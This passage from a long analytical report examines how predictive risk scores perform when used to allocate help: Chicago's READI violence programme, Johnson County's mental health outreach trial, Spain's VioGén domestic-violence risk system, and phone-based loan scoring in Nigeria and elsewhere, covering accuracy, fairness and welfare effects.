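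Men referred by outreach workers were also far more likely to join than men on the model's list. Outreach workers could not find many of the men on the list, and some of those they found did not trust them. The workers' own referrals were often men they already knew and had judged ready for a change.

Among these men, participation reduced arrests for shootings and homicides by 79% (adjusted p = 0.03) and the number of times they were shot or killed by 43% (adjusted p = 0.08). Participation had no clear effect on men referred by the model. Low take-up makes that estimate imprecise, but the difference between the groups is larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03).

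The model still appeared to be useful. When Bhatt and colleagues divided the outreach workers' referrals by risk score, they found that READI's benefits were concentrated among men whom the model also rated as high risk. Three-quarters of the referrals had a score below the median or no score, and for them the estimated effect on violence was close to zero.

This analysis is exploratory, the groups are small, and it is unclear why both would be needed. Perhaps lower-risk men were involved in too little violence for the programme to reduce, and the model's high-risk referrals lacked the relationship with an outreach worker that they needed. If that is right, a city could keep the model's referrals and put more effort into building trust with those men. If outreach workers are instead good at spotting who will respond, the city should let them choose from the model's list.

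### Johnson County: a phone call from the mental health team

READI spent tens of thousands of dollars on each participant. Johnson County, Kansas, in the suburbs of Kansas City, tried a much cheaper approach. Many people there with untreated mental illness cycled in and out of jail, and the county usually learned that they needed help only after a crisis. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted who would return to jail within a year, so that the county's mobile crisis team could contact them before then.

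The model was a random forest built from records of the jail, the mental health centre, the health department, ambulance crews and two city police departments. Its inputs included a person's age, past jail bookings, time since release and history of mental health care. In a test on past data, 82 of the 100 people it ranked highest returned to jail within a year. That was only slightly better than ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year, which would have found about 73.

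The researchers suspected that the people most likely to return to jail might have problems too severe for a call to help, and that people at moderate risk would respond better. They designed the trial to find out, so it is a rough test of who would respond, which is the question behind the triage score.

About 8,000 residents were eligible at any time. All had left jail within the past three years and had some record of mental health or drug problems. The county randomly assigned each person to the outreach group or the control group. Every month the team received 100 names from the outreach group: 40 of the 50 people with the highest scores, 40 drawn at random from the middle fifth of scores, and 20 from the bottom two-fifths. Staff tried to reach each person by phone and then by knocking on their door. The control group could still get the county's usual services.

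The analysis compares everyone selected for outreach, whether or not the team reached them, with their counterparts in the control group. These are the results for the top tier over one year. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of outreach | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | +3.9 to +17.7 | 0.002 |
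| Entered a county care programme | 10% | +4.5 points | −1.0 to +10.0 | 0.10 |
| Needed an ambulance | 17% | −2.9 points | −9.2 to +3.4 | 0.37 |
| Arrested | 24% | −6.0 points | −13.3 to +1.3 | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | −12.5 to +5.1 | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25.1 to +1.5 | 0.08 |

The rise in the use of services would remain statistically significant even after a strict correction for testing six outcomes. A phone call and a visit brought in people whom the county's existing programmes were not reaching.

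The evidence that outreach kept people from being arrested or jailed is suggestive at best. Arrests and days in jail both fell by about a quarter, which would be a large effect for so little effort, but either result could be due to chance. Bookings did not clearly change, and Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why this result is less clear than the one for arrests. First, many bookings follow a missed court date in an old case, which may raise the baseline rate and make the estimate less precise. Second, arrests include cases in which police released the person with a notice to appear in court, and mental health care may prevent these less serious cases more easily. The arrest figures cover only the county's two largest cities, and the jail figures leave out time in state prison.

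More people in the middle and bottom tiers also used services, but the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent. The researchers' suspicion about the highest-risk people was wrong, at least for this kind of help. The trial can't show where on the scale outreach stops being worthwhile, because it left a wide gap between the top 50 and the middle tier.

Covid-19 arrived partway through the follow-up. Jail bookings in the county fell by about 40%, and the team replaced home visits with letters. Among people who joined the trial before October 2019, and so had at least six months of follow-up before the pandemic, arrests fell by an estimated 7.3 points. Among those who joined later, they fell by an estimated 3.7 points. Neither estimate is close to significant, so the pandemic may have hidden a larger benefit, or the benefit may have been small regardless of the pandemic.

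The paper is a preprint, and it gives two different sample sizes. The text has 3,221 people in the trial, 1,009 of them in the top tier, while a table has 1,523 and 508. The smaller figures are almost certainly correct. Enrolment ran from May 2019 to January 2020, and nine monthly lists of 100 people, with an equal number of controls, could not have included more than 1,800. The published standard errors are also about right for 508 people and too large for 1,009.

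### Fairness when the score allocates help

Critics of COMPAS worried most about false positives, but in Johnson County a false positive meant only an unnecessary phone call. A false negative was more serious there, because someone who was heading back to jail got no call. Saunders and colleagues similarly argue about Chicago that false positives matter little when the response is cheap and harmless but become a serious problem when it is invasive.

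The natural way to check such a system for fairness is to compare its recall across groups. Recall is the share of people who turn out to need help whom the system reaches, and it equals one minus the false negative rate. Rodolfa and colleagues argue for this comparison because it shows whether people in need have the same chance of getting help whatever their race.

By this measure their model was unfair. In related work on the same risk score, they found that among people who later returned to jail, it selected white people at a rate 50% higher than non-white people. The remedy was a separate threshold for each group. Suppose, for example, that the team can call 100 people, and that 400 white and 400 non-white residents will return to jail.

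| | One threshold for everyone | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| White people called who would return to jail | 48 of 400 (12%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Non-white people called who would return to jail | 32 of 400 (8%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| People called who would not return to jail | 20 | 20 |

The county raises the threshold slightly for white residents and lowers it slightly for non-white ones. If the people added to the list and those removed are about equally likely to return to jail, the team still makes 80 useful calls out of 100. Rodolfa and colleagues report roughly this result with the real scores, where equalising recall did not reduce the model's overall precision. They tested this on the model's predictions, not as part of the trial, and intended to apply such methods as the county moved towards regular use.

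Corbett-Davies and Goel objected that separate thresholds for detention would jail some people needlessly and release others who are more dangerous. That objection is weaker in Johnson County, because the white residents who lose their place miss a phone call, and the people who replace them need it about as much. Giving a place to one person still takes it from another, but hiring more staff could avoid that loss.

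The value of equal recall depends on how well need is measured. The model treats a return to jail as the sign that a person needed help. Someone with severe depression who never breaks the law gets a low score, and if police are quicker to arrest one group for the same behaviour, that group will appear to need more help. Recall also doesn't measure whether help works equally well for everyone who receives it, and the trial was too small to test this.

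### Punishment for crimes that have not happened

Campaign groups such as Fair Trials and Amnesty International object to predicting whether individuals will commit crimes, whatever threshold is used, arguing that it treats people as suspects before they have done anything, contrary to the presumption of innocence. In June 2026 Amnesty called for a ban on automated risk profiling in policing, migration and welfare. According to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, Amnesty argues that such systems turn "statistical, hypothetical suspects into actual suspects" and entrench discrimination against groups over-represented in the data. The European Union already bans some crime prediction.

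Amnesty also argues that the data needed to predict an individual's crimes cannot exist, because human behaviour is indeterminate. This is too strong if it means that prediction is no better than guesswork. About half of the top-tier control group in Johnson County returned to jail within a year, as the researchers had expected from the model. But Amnesty is right to be cautious about predictions for individuals. READI's control group was chosen for extreme risk, yet 84% of the men were neither arrested for a violent gun crime nor recorded as the victim of one in the next 18 months, so a police officer who treated each of them as a future gunman would usually have been wrong.

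The objection from the presumption of innocence applies well to the Chicago police list. People on it faced closer surveillance, possible suspicion after any nearby shooting and the threat of harsher charges, partly because of arrests that had never led to a conviction. Closer surveillance was the most common result, and no judge reviews a decision to watch someone more closely. Such decisions therefore fall outside one defence of police predictions, which Saunders and colleagues attribute to the legal scholar Michael Tonry, that a judge reviews the case before anyone is punished.

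An offer of a job or a counselling appointment is different because it penalises no one. A man who turned READI down was no worse off than before. The presumption of innocence limits what the state may do to people who have not been convicted, but it does not forbid helping them. A ban broad enough to cover READI or Johnson County's outreach would have spared no one a punishment, and it would have stopped a programme that brought more people into mental health care.

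Yet an offer of help can easily become a threat. Several Chicago police commanders told the inspector general that the list existed only to choose people for custom notifications, the visits that were supposed to lead to social services. But these visits also exposed people to harsher charges later. The risk is greatest when the agency offering help can also arrest the person who refuses it, or shares its list with an agency that can.

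Johnson County's linked records also raise privacy concerns. By January 2021 they covered nearly 1.5 million people, including patients of its mental health centre and people who had been in an ambulance. The county removed names from the records the researchers used and shared them under strict agreements, but the researchers acknowledge that someone could still re-identify people in such detailed data. During the trial, the crisis team got the names of the people to call but not their risk scores, whereas in Chicago any officer could look up a score before approaching someone in the street.

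## VioGén in Spain: scoring the danger to victims of domestic violence

Spanish police have used VioGén since July 2007 to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A score that is too low can leave a woman without police protection from a man who goes on to kill her, whereas in Johnson County it meant that someone missed a phone call. VioGén covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Spain's Ministry of the Interior, 2025), which sets out the current protocol, reports that police had made more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women by January 2025.

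### From 35 questions to a level of protection

A police officer interviews the woman and fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, such as whether the violence has escalated in the past six months, whether the man abuses alcohol or drugs, and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The officer should try to check her account with witnesses, relatives and the man. The software produces a risk level before she leaves the station, and the officer has up to 72 hours to correct the form.

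*A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2021) describes how VioGén's designers built an earlier version of its formula from 6,613 cases. They calculated each indicator's odds ratio for new violence within six months. The software adds up the odds ratios of the indicators present and compares the total with thresholds that the designers chose by judgement. The current version does not use machine learning, and its thresholds stay fixed as new cases come in.

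At each level, police must take set measures, in addition to those for the levels below, and reassess the case by a deadline using a shorter-term follow-up form. The case counts come from *Mujeres víctimas de violencia en la pareja o expareja con atención policial*, an official annual report by the Observatorio Estatal de Violencia sobre la Mujer. They predate the 2025 protocol, so "low" here includes 43,595 cases then rated "negligible", a level that no longer exists.

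| Level | Main measures | Next review within | Active cases, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24-hour police contact number, safety advice, follow-up calls or visits | 60 days with a court order in force, otherwise 90 | 87,490 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, work and children's school; escort to court if there is a risk | 30 days | 13,611 |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements; police ask prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days | 849 |
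| Extreme | Round-the-clock protection for her, intensive monitoring of him | 72 hours | 12 |

Officers complete the full 35-item form again after a new complaint or a breach of a court order. They may raise the risk level if they know something the form does not capture, but they may not lower it. An unnecessarily high rating does the woman little harm, but it takes officers away from other victims and puts a man who may not have been convicted under surveillance.

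### Accuracy and effects

VioGén predicts about as well as other tools of its kind. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days, during which police recorded new violence in 14.3% of them. The tool's AUC was 0.62. López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, two of whom work for the ministry, reported an AUC of 0.64 for the next version in *Intimate partner homicide risk assessment by police in Spain* (2021). *Matching batterer typologies with recidivism risk* cites a meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.657 for comparable tools.

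In that version, about 8% of women rated negligible and 14% of those rated low suffered new violence, compared with 54% at the two highest levels. The false negative rate was 18% and the false positive rate 66%. Both rates seem to count every rating above negligible as an alert, since 92% of unflagged women suffered no new violence, which matches the result for the negligible level. If so, the 18% makes the system look better than it was, because a woman rated low counts as correctly identified if her partner attacks her again, even though the police may have done little more than phone her.

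Protection also distorts the figures in the other direction, because a woman whom officers guard successfully counts as a false positive.

The ministry says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007, and calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped. But this before-and-after comparison doesn't separate VioGén's effect from that of other measures Spain was introducing under a 2004 law on violence against women, and it leaves out attacks that women did not report. Police protection may well have prevented many attacks, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the benefit came from using a score to allocate that protection.

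### Why killings are so hard to predict

Current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and 2024, and VioGén had assessed 247 of them. Police had not known about the others, so no score could have helped them. The ministry would not release the ratings of the 247. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation published in The Star, found ratings for 98 women in judicial reports on killings. VioGén had rated 55 of these women at negligible or low risk.

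However, about 86% of all active cases at the end of 2024 had one of those two ratings. Taken at face value, these proportions mean women rated medium or above were killed at more than four times the rate of the other women. The comparison is rough because the mix of ratings has changed over the years. The ministry also objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others.

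López-Ossorio and colleagues tried to improve the forecasts with a second scale, which the software calculates from the same form. They compared 159 killings with 2,000 other cases and found 13 indicators associated with killing. The strongest was a suicide threat by the man, with an odds ratio of 8. Earlier complaints, physical violence and the use of weapons did not distinguish killings from other cases. When the new scale signals danger, the software can raise a rating of medium or below.

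The scale had a false negative rate of 16% and a false positive rate of 40%. By 2024, 247 of the 814,000 women in VioGén had been killed, or about 3 per 10,000. At that rate, 30 of every 100,000 women would be killed. The right-hand column uses a stricter threshold, with error rates calculated from the study's results.

| | Scale's usual threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 16% | 52% |
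| False positive rate | 40% | 9% |
| Deaths foreseen | 25 | 14 |
| Deaths missed | 5 | 16 |
| False alerts | about 40,000 | about 9,000 |
| Alerts per death foreseen | about 1,600 | about 600 |

The stricter threshold misses more than half of the deaths and still flags about ten times as many women as were rated at high or extreme risk at the end of 2024. Even a much better tool, with a false positive rate of 1% and the same false negative rate of 16%, would produce about 40 alerts for each death it correctly predicted.

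The study itself reports a positive predictive value of 19%, or about one death for every five alerts. The figure is this high because 10% of the women in the test sample had been killed. The study may also understate the error rates. Only 28% of the killed women had previously reported the man. For the others, professionals completed the form after the killing, using information from teams that review such deaths, and hindsight may have made the warning signs look clearer.

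Many of the women falsely flagged would still be in danger of further violence, so extra protection for them would not necessarily be wasted. But police can't give round-the-clock protection to everyone who might be killed, and they can't lock up every suspect. *Against All Odds, Femicide Did Not Increase During the First Year* reports that Spanish police identified between 53,000 and 59,000 domestic assault suspects a year from 2017 to 2019, about as many as the country's prisons held.

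### When officers and judges trust a low score

Critics say that police leave the decision to the software. They often say that officers accept its rating 95% of the time, a figure that comes from a 2014 study, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues analyzed about 250,000 follow-up assessments of cases that began in 2016 and 2017, and found that officers kept the suggested level in 87% of them, raised it in 9% and lowered it in 4%.

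Police kept 88% of VioGén's "negligible" ratings but only 62% of its "extreme" ones, perhaps because extreme cases need so many officers.

High agreement doesn't prove that officers defer to the score, because the officer who fills in the form already knows the case and may agree with the result. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests that people should state their own decision before they see the software's. That would show how often the score changes an officer's mind. It would also help show whether officers raise the score in the right cases, which matters because most American bail judges made outcomes worse when they overrode a score.

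A low rating can also influence a court. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused a restraining order, citing that rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly and protect her.

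AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a judge who refused to stop a father from seeing his two daughters, partly because police had rated the case as low risk. Seven months later, he killed both girls. The current protocol has a separate alert for children in danger. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that VioGén is only one of the things she considers, and that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low risk ratings.

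### Questions asked at the worst moment

The score depends on what a woman is able to tell the police, often within hours of an attack. Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, interviewed survivors for an outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. More than 80% of them reported problems with the questionnaire, and only 35% knew their own score. Many women are in shock when they report an attack and struggle to follow the questions.

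Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, was tired during her police interview in 2022 and wanted to go home. She got a low risk rating, and he killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours told the New York Times that police had never interviewed them. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly got low ratings because she was ashamed to tell the whole story to officers, some of whom she knew. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her rating rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

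These omissions also affect the data behind the formula, which include new violence only when police learn of it. A group that fears the police can therefore look safer than it is. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues found five times more killings after an earlier complaint among women born abroad than among women born in Spain. They present this as evidence against the belief that foreign-born women suffer less repeat violence after going to the police.

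### The dispute over an outside audit

Most of the research on VioGén is by people who helped build it. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reports that the published results are fairly positive but that critics object to this lack of independence. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit. According to Eticas (2024), the ministry agreed to a first meeting only after a member of Congress helped arrange one, and it never accepted the offer. Eticas then audited VioGén without access to the system's data.

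Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismisses the audit for its lack of data. He also fears that giving outsiders access could endanger the women in the system and compromise its procedures. He is right that the missing data weakens the audit. For example, Eticas says that only 3% of victims get a rating of medium or above, while official counts show 13% of active cases at the end of 2021, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

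The security argument is weaker, because the ministry gave Quijano-Sánchez's team anonymized records of tens of thousands of cases. One team member worked for the ministry, but the same safeguards could apply to independent researchers. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) concludes that VioGén is likely to count as a high-risk system under the European Union's AI Act, so outside scrutiny may also increase.

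### The 2025 revision

The ministry moved to a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and the new protocol took effect the following summer, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. The protocol's most visible change is that it drops the "negligible" risk level. The ministry acknowledges that this label was hard to reconcile with the serious attacks that sometimes followed. Women who would have received that rating are now rated low risk, and the police must contact them and give them a 24-hour number.

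A judge can therefore no longer cite a "negligible" rating, but a woman at low risk without a court order may still wait 90 days for a reassessment, as under the old label.

The protocol also requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. It advises them to interview her in private and, as far as possible, without a time limit. These measures address some of Eticas' criticisms, but they will be hard to follow in places where, according to a police union, one officer may be responsible for more than 100 victims.

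Comparing repeat violence at the "low" level before and after the revision would be misleading. Women rated "negligible" suffered less repeat violence than those rated "low", so merging the two groups would lower the rate at the new "low" level even if no woman were safer.

### Machine learning against the questionnaire

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues tested whether machine learning could improve on the follow-up form. They trained boosted trees, the same kind of model as in the New York bail study, to choose a protection level. If a woman suffered no new violence before her next assessment, they treated the officers' rating as correct. If she did suffer new violence, the correct level was generally the lowest one that would have required a review before it happened. For an attack ten days after a low rating, that would be "high", which requires a review within seven days.

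| | Correct level | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén's existing formula | 80.6% | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| Machine learning, same form only | 78.8% | 15.5% | 5.8% |
| Machine learning with case history, ages and location added | 81.2% | 11.5% | 7.2% |

Machine learning did no better than the simple weighted sum when it used only the answers on the form. Most of the improvement came from the case history, such as earlier ratings and whether answers had changed since the last assessment. Police already have this information, so VioGén could use it with little extra effort.

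The researchers say the best model could have prevented more than 10,000 cases of repeat violence. That estimate assumes that an earlier review stops an attack, which the study did not test. The comparison is also biased towards the existing formula, because officers had seen its suggestion before they assigned the level that usually counted as correct. The improved model would need more police time, since it nearly doubled the share of ratings that were too high.

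## Phone-based loans in Nigeria: a randomized trial that measured well-being

A lender's score normally predicts whether a borrower will repay, whereas VioGén's is meant to predict harm to the woman whose case it scores. A lender with an accurate score can therefore still refuse people whom a loan would help. In Nigeria, a phone-based lender approved a random group of applicants regardless of their score. About three months later, researchers asked them how they were feeling. *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) reports that approval substantially improved subjective well-being among people whom the lender would otherwise have refused.

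### From phone records to a loan

Many people in developing countries have mobile phones but no formal financial history for a lender to check. Lenders have therefore turned to alternative data, which come from outside the traditional credit record. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, tested this with call records from a South American telephone company that had given its customers credit. The fifth of customers whom their model rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it rated safest. For people with thin files (credit records with too little history for an accurate score), the model did better than models built on credit bureau data. It did about as well for people with no credit history, whom the bureau models could not score.

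The lender in the Nigerian trial was Branch, according to *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022), a review of eight studies. Applicants install an app, and Branch scores them with a secret formula based on how they use their smartphones. The trial's analysis plan, *Welfare Impacts of Micro-Loans in Nigeria* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2020), lists information a phone can reveal, such as the number of text messages and contacts, and how often the messages record late payments, gambling or loans from other lenders.

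Loans ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 naira ($2.60 to $528) and were typically due after 28 days, at 15% to 22% interest a month. The average first loan was about 5,600 naira ($15), so at 20% the borrower would owe 6,720 naira four weeks later. Branch charged no late fee, but anyone who defaulted could not borrow again. Borrowers who repaid their loans qualified for gradually larger ones.

### The trial and its results

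The trial covered 46,937 people, a random 8% of those who installed the app between August 2019 and February 2020. Branch approved about half of them regardless of score, unless the application looked fraudulent, and applied its usual threshold to the rest. It also set the maximum first loan at random, between 1,000 and 13,000 naira, which let the researchers separate the effect of getting a loan from the effect of getting a bigger one.

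The working paper *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports detailed results for 1,618 people who answered a phone survey. Its index of subjective well-being gives equal weight to life satisfaction and the PHQ-9, a standard set of nine questions about symptoms of depression.

Automatic approval made little difference to people above the threshold, because Branch would have approved them anyway. Among people below it, approval raised the share with a loan from any source by 37 percentage points and increased borrowing from Branch by an average of $30. The table gives the effects on these people's welfare, with confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

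| Outcome | Effect of approval (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective well-being | +0.28 | +0.07 to +0.49 |
| Coping with shocks without cutting back | +0.01 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Access to money in an emergency | −0.07 | −0.26 to +0.12 |
| Women's economic empowerment | −0.09 | −0.24 to +0.06 |

The exact estimate for well-being is 0.281 (p = 0.008). Most of it comes from lower depression scores, and the rise in life satisfaction was not statistically significant. The 2025 article's abstract reports the same pattern but gives no figure. A strict correction for testing five indices (the four in the table and one of financial health) would raise the p-value to 0.04, so the result is reasonably strong but not overwhelming.

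Income, spending and savings did not change significantly. Björkegren and colleagues say they can rule out large effects on income and spending. For spending, this claim is too strong, because the confidence interval around their near-zero estimate runs from a fall of roughly 40% to a rise of roughly 65%.

Larger loans had no detectable effect on well-being. The largest first offer raised well-being by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations compared with the smallest. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.19, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

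### Whether such a small loan could do so much

The effect on well-being is surprisingly large. Björkegren and colleagues cite a review in which cash transfers improved mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations. Those transfers averaged more than ten times the extra amount people borrowed in Nigeria, and recipients did not have to repay them. If the whole benefit in Nigeria went to people who got a loan only because of the trial, their well-being would have improved by an average of about 0.76 standard deviations.

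The possible explanations are all speculative. One is that applicants asked for money when they needed it, often for everyday expenses, medical bills or rent, whereas a cash programme pays on its own schedule. Approval also reduced borrowing from friends and family, which may have spared people some embarrassment. People may also feel more secure simply because they know they can borrow again, which would spread the benefit over more people and make 0.76 too high.

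People who had received a loan may also have given more cheerful answers because they associated the survey with the lender. The interviewers told them that the lender would not see their answers, which should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

A more serious concern is that few people took part in the survey.

| | Approved automatically | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 22,978 | 23,959 |
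| Agreed to take part | 2,079 | 2,471 |
| Completed the survey | 922 | 1,135 |
| Completed it and had a credit score | 634 | 984 |
| Final sample as a share of those assigned | 2.8% | 4.1% |

The analysis covers about 3% of the people in the trial. They received 3,600 naira of phone credit for taking part, nearly two-thirds of the average first loan, so the survey may have attracted people who were short of money. Borrowers who had defaulted may have ignored a text message about their lender. If so, the survey missed some of the people whom approval had harmed.

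Leaving out people without credit scores also shrank the groups at different rates. Of those who completed the survey, 31% of the automatically approved group had no score, compared with 13% of the usual-threshold group. An engineering error may partly explain the gap. It delayed the assignment of some people to the usual-threshold group, and by then more of them may have opened the app and received a score. If so, leaving out people without scores could make the groups more alike. The researchers also weighted the data for differences in timing and found that the groups were similar in age, education and other fixed characteristics. But nobody measured depression before the loans, so the researchers could not directly check whether the groups started out equally depressed.

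The estimate also depends on far fewer than 1,618 people, because only those below the threshold provide a real test. The standard errors suggest there were about 300.

The survey took place after only three months, when borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the credit they had received, so many had enjoyed the benefit of the money but not the full cost. Only 7% of loans ended in default, but 23% of all borrowers in the sample defaulted at least once, and the rate was probably higher among those the score would have refused a loan. Borrowers who defaulted lost access to further loans from Branch. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, on digital credit in sub-Saharan Africa, notes that many borrowers default because of a temporary setback and then lose a source of credit they value.

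### What this means for credit scores

The trial is good evidence that a score designed to predict repayment can exclude people who would benefit from a loan, but it does not show that these people benefit more than those the score accepts. Branch did not refuse loans to a random group of high scorers, so the trial could not measure how loans affected their well-being. Among people below the threshold, the benefit appeared larger for those with the lowest scores and for the unemployed, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

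The trial also does not show that scoring people with phone data is better than other ways of lending. Both groups applied to the same lender through the same app, and they differed only in whether a low score could count against them. To learn whether phone data improve borrowers' lives, researchers would have to compare Branch's method with another, such as decisions by loan officers.

Approving everyone regardless of score isn't a workable policy either. A later analysis of the same data estimated that the lender lost money on the lowest scorers. A lender with this policy would have to recover those losses from borrowers who repay, or stop lending.

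### Kenya, Malawi and South Africa

Researchers in Kenya and Malawi have also studied phone-based loans by comparing people just above and just below the score needed to qualify. Their findings apply only to people near the cutoff, while the Nigerian trial included applicants far below it.

| | Nigeria (Branch) | Kenya (M-Shwari) | Malawi (Kutchova) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic price | 15–22% a month | 7.5% a month | 10% for 15 days |
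| Extra borrowing from the lender | $30 | about $10 | about $2 |
| Time between access and survey | about 3 months | at least 18 months | 3 to 9 months |
| Clearest benefit | Less depression | Fewer cuts in spending after a shock | More satisfaction with finances |

M-Shwari is a savings and loan service that runs on Kenya's mobile money system. In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019) found that 34% of eligible people took a loan. After a setback such as an illness or a lost job, households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to forgo an expense. This benefit is modest, since Robinson and colleagues calculate that over 61% of households with access still had to cut back. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks*, borrowers also spent more on education,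 but their savings and productive assets did not grow.

The Kenyan result doesn't contradict the null result on resilience in Nigeria. When Björkegren and colleagues measured resilience the same way as the Kenyan study, their confidence interval was wide enough to include the Kenyan estimate. The participants in Kenya had also held their accounts for much longer.

In Malawi, the lender scored 590,000 people on their use of mobile money, and about 44,000 new customers qualified. The cutoff depended on how much money the partner bank had to lend. Most people who qualified could borrow only about $1.40, enough for a kilogram of rice. In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023) found that access to the loans raised the share of people satisfied with their financial well-being by 12 percentage points, from 55%. A broader index of financial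 security did not change. As in Nigeria, the effect on how people felt is large for such a small loan. Only about a third of people just above the cutoff borrowed, so if only borrowers benefited, the share of them who were satisfied would have to have risen by about 35 points.

The South African trial described earlier is the best reason to worry about what happens later. In that trial, loan approval probably worsened mental health within a year, despite its other benefits. Björkegren and colleagues cite a separate analysis of the trial by Fernald and co-authors, which found that depressive symptoms fell from 15% to 2% among men and did not change significantly among women, but that stress increased. A loan may therefore relieve depression and still leave people more worried about repaying it. The Nigerian index did not include a separate measure of stress, so it could have missed such an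 increase.

### Average benefits and particular harms

Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* (2024) summarizes the organisation's joint review with the Center for Effective Global Action. The review concludes that small phone-based loans have not improved the average borrower's finances but have modestly improved subjective well-being. Studies that can separate cause from correlation did not find that the loans harmed borrowers, but descriptive studies found growing debt stress, hidden prices, overcharging, fraud and abusive debt collection.

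Both findings can be true. Suppose that 90 out of 100 borrowers gain 0.2 standard deviations of well-being and the other 10 lose a full standard deviation. The average gain is 0.08, so a study that reported only averages would show a small benefit. Robinson and colleagues point out that the existing studies were too small to detect such differences between borrowers. The studies also mostly involved large, well-known lenders, while fraud is more likely among obscure apps. In India, aggressive debt collection by unlicensed apps became so serious that the central bank had many of them removed from Google's app store, according to Brailovskaya and colleagues.

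Even an established lender can mistreat its customers, as one did in Malawi. Its published terms set a late fee of 2.5% for every 15 days, but it charged 12.5% once a loan was overdue and another 10% after 15 more days. Borrowers learned of the first charge only in a message 22 hours before the deadline. They repaid only 38% of loans in full on time and another 47% in full but late. The late repayments often came from borrowers who had enough money to pay on time, but the lender took it from their mobile accounts minutes after the deadline and added the fee.

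The most profitable customers were therefore people who paid late. Brailovskaya and colleagues suspect that the lender's score was designed to predict repayment, but they expect future versions to account for the profit from late payment. A lender using such a score would seek out borrowers who make expensive mistakes, so more accurate prediction would make borrowers worse off.

A 15-minute automated phone lesson taught people more about the loans but did not reduce defaults. It made people slightly more likely to borrow, and the share who had defaulted at least once rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 19.7%. The lesson also understated the late fee because the researchers had relied on the published terms. Making borrowers wait longer looks more promising. Robinson and colleagues describe a study of an online lender in Mexico in which roughly doubling the wait for a loan reduced defaults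 by 21%.

The evidence on over-borrowing is mixed. American payday borrowers tend to underestimate how often they will borrow again. In Nigeria, people put their chance of borrowing from Branch again within a month at 62% on average, but only 42% did. Of the customers surveyed, 94% said they did not regret borrowing. These results are mildly reassuring, although customers who did regret borrowing may have been less likely to answer.

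More recent data from Kenya are less encouraging. *Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?* (Kirui, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) used national surveys from 2019, 2021 and 2024. People with loans from apps were less likely to have emergency savings and less able to cope financially for long, whereas people who saved through mobile banking were better prepared for emergencies. The researchers adjusted for income, education and other factors, but the surveys can't show that the loans caused the difference, because people who are already in trouble are more likely to turn to a lending app.

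### Scoring borrowers for welfare as well as profit

If a score that predicts repayment misses people who would benefit from a loan, a lender could try to predict the benefit too. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* describes plans to give lenders a score that predicts benefit, to use alongside the repayment score. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare*, an anonymous 2023 conference submission, tests the idea on data from the Nigerian trial.

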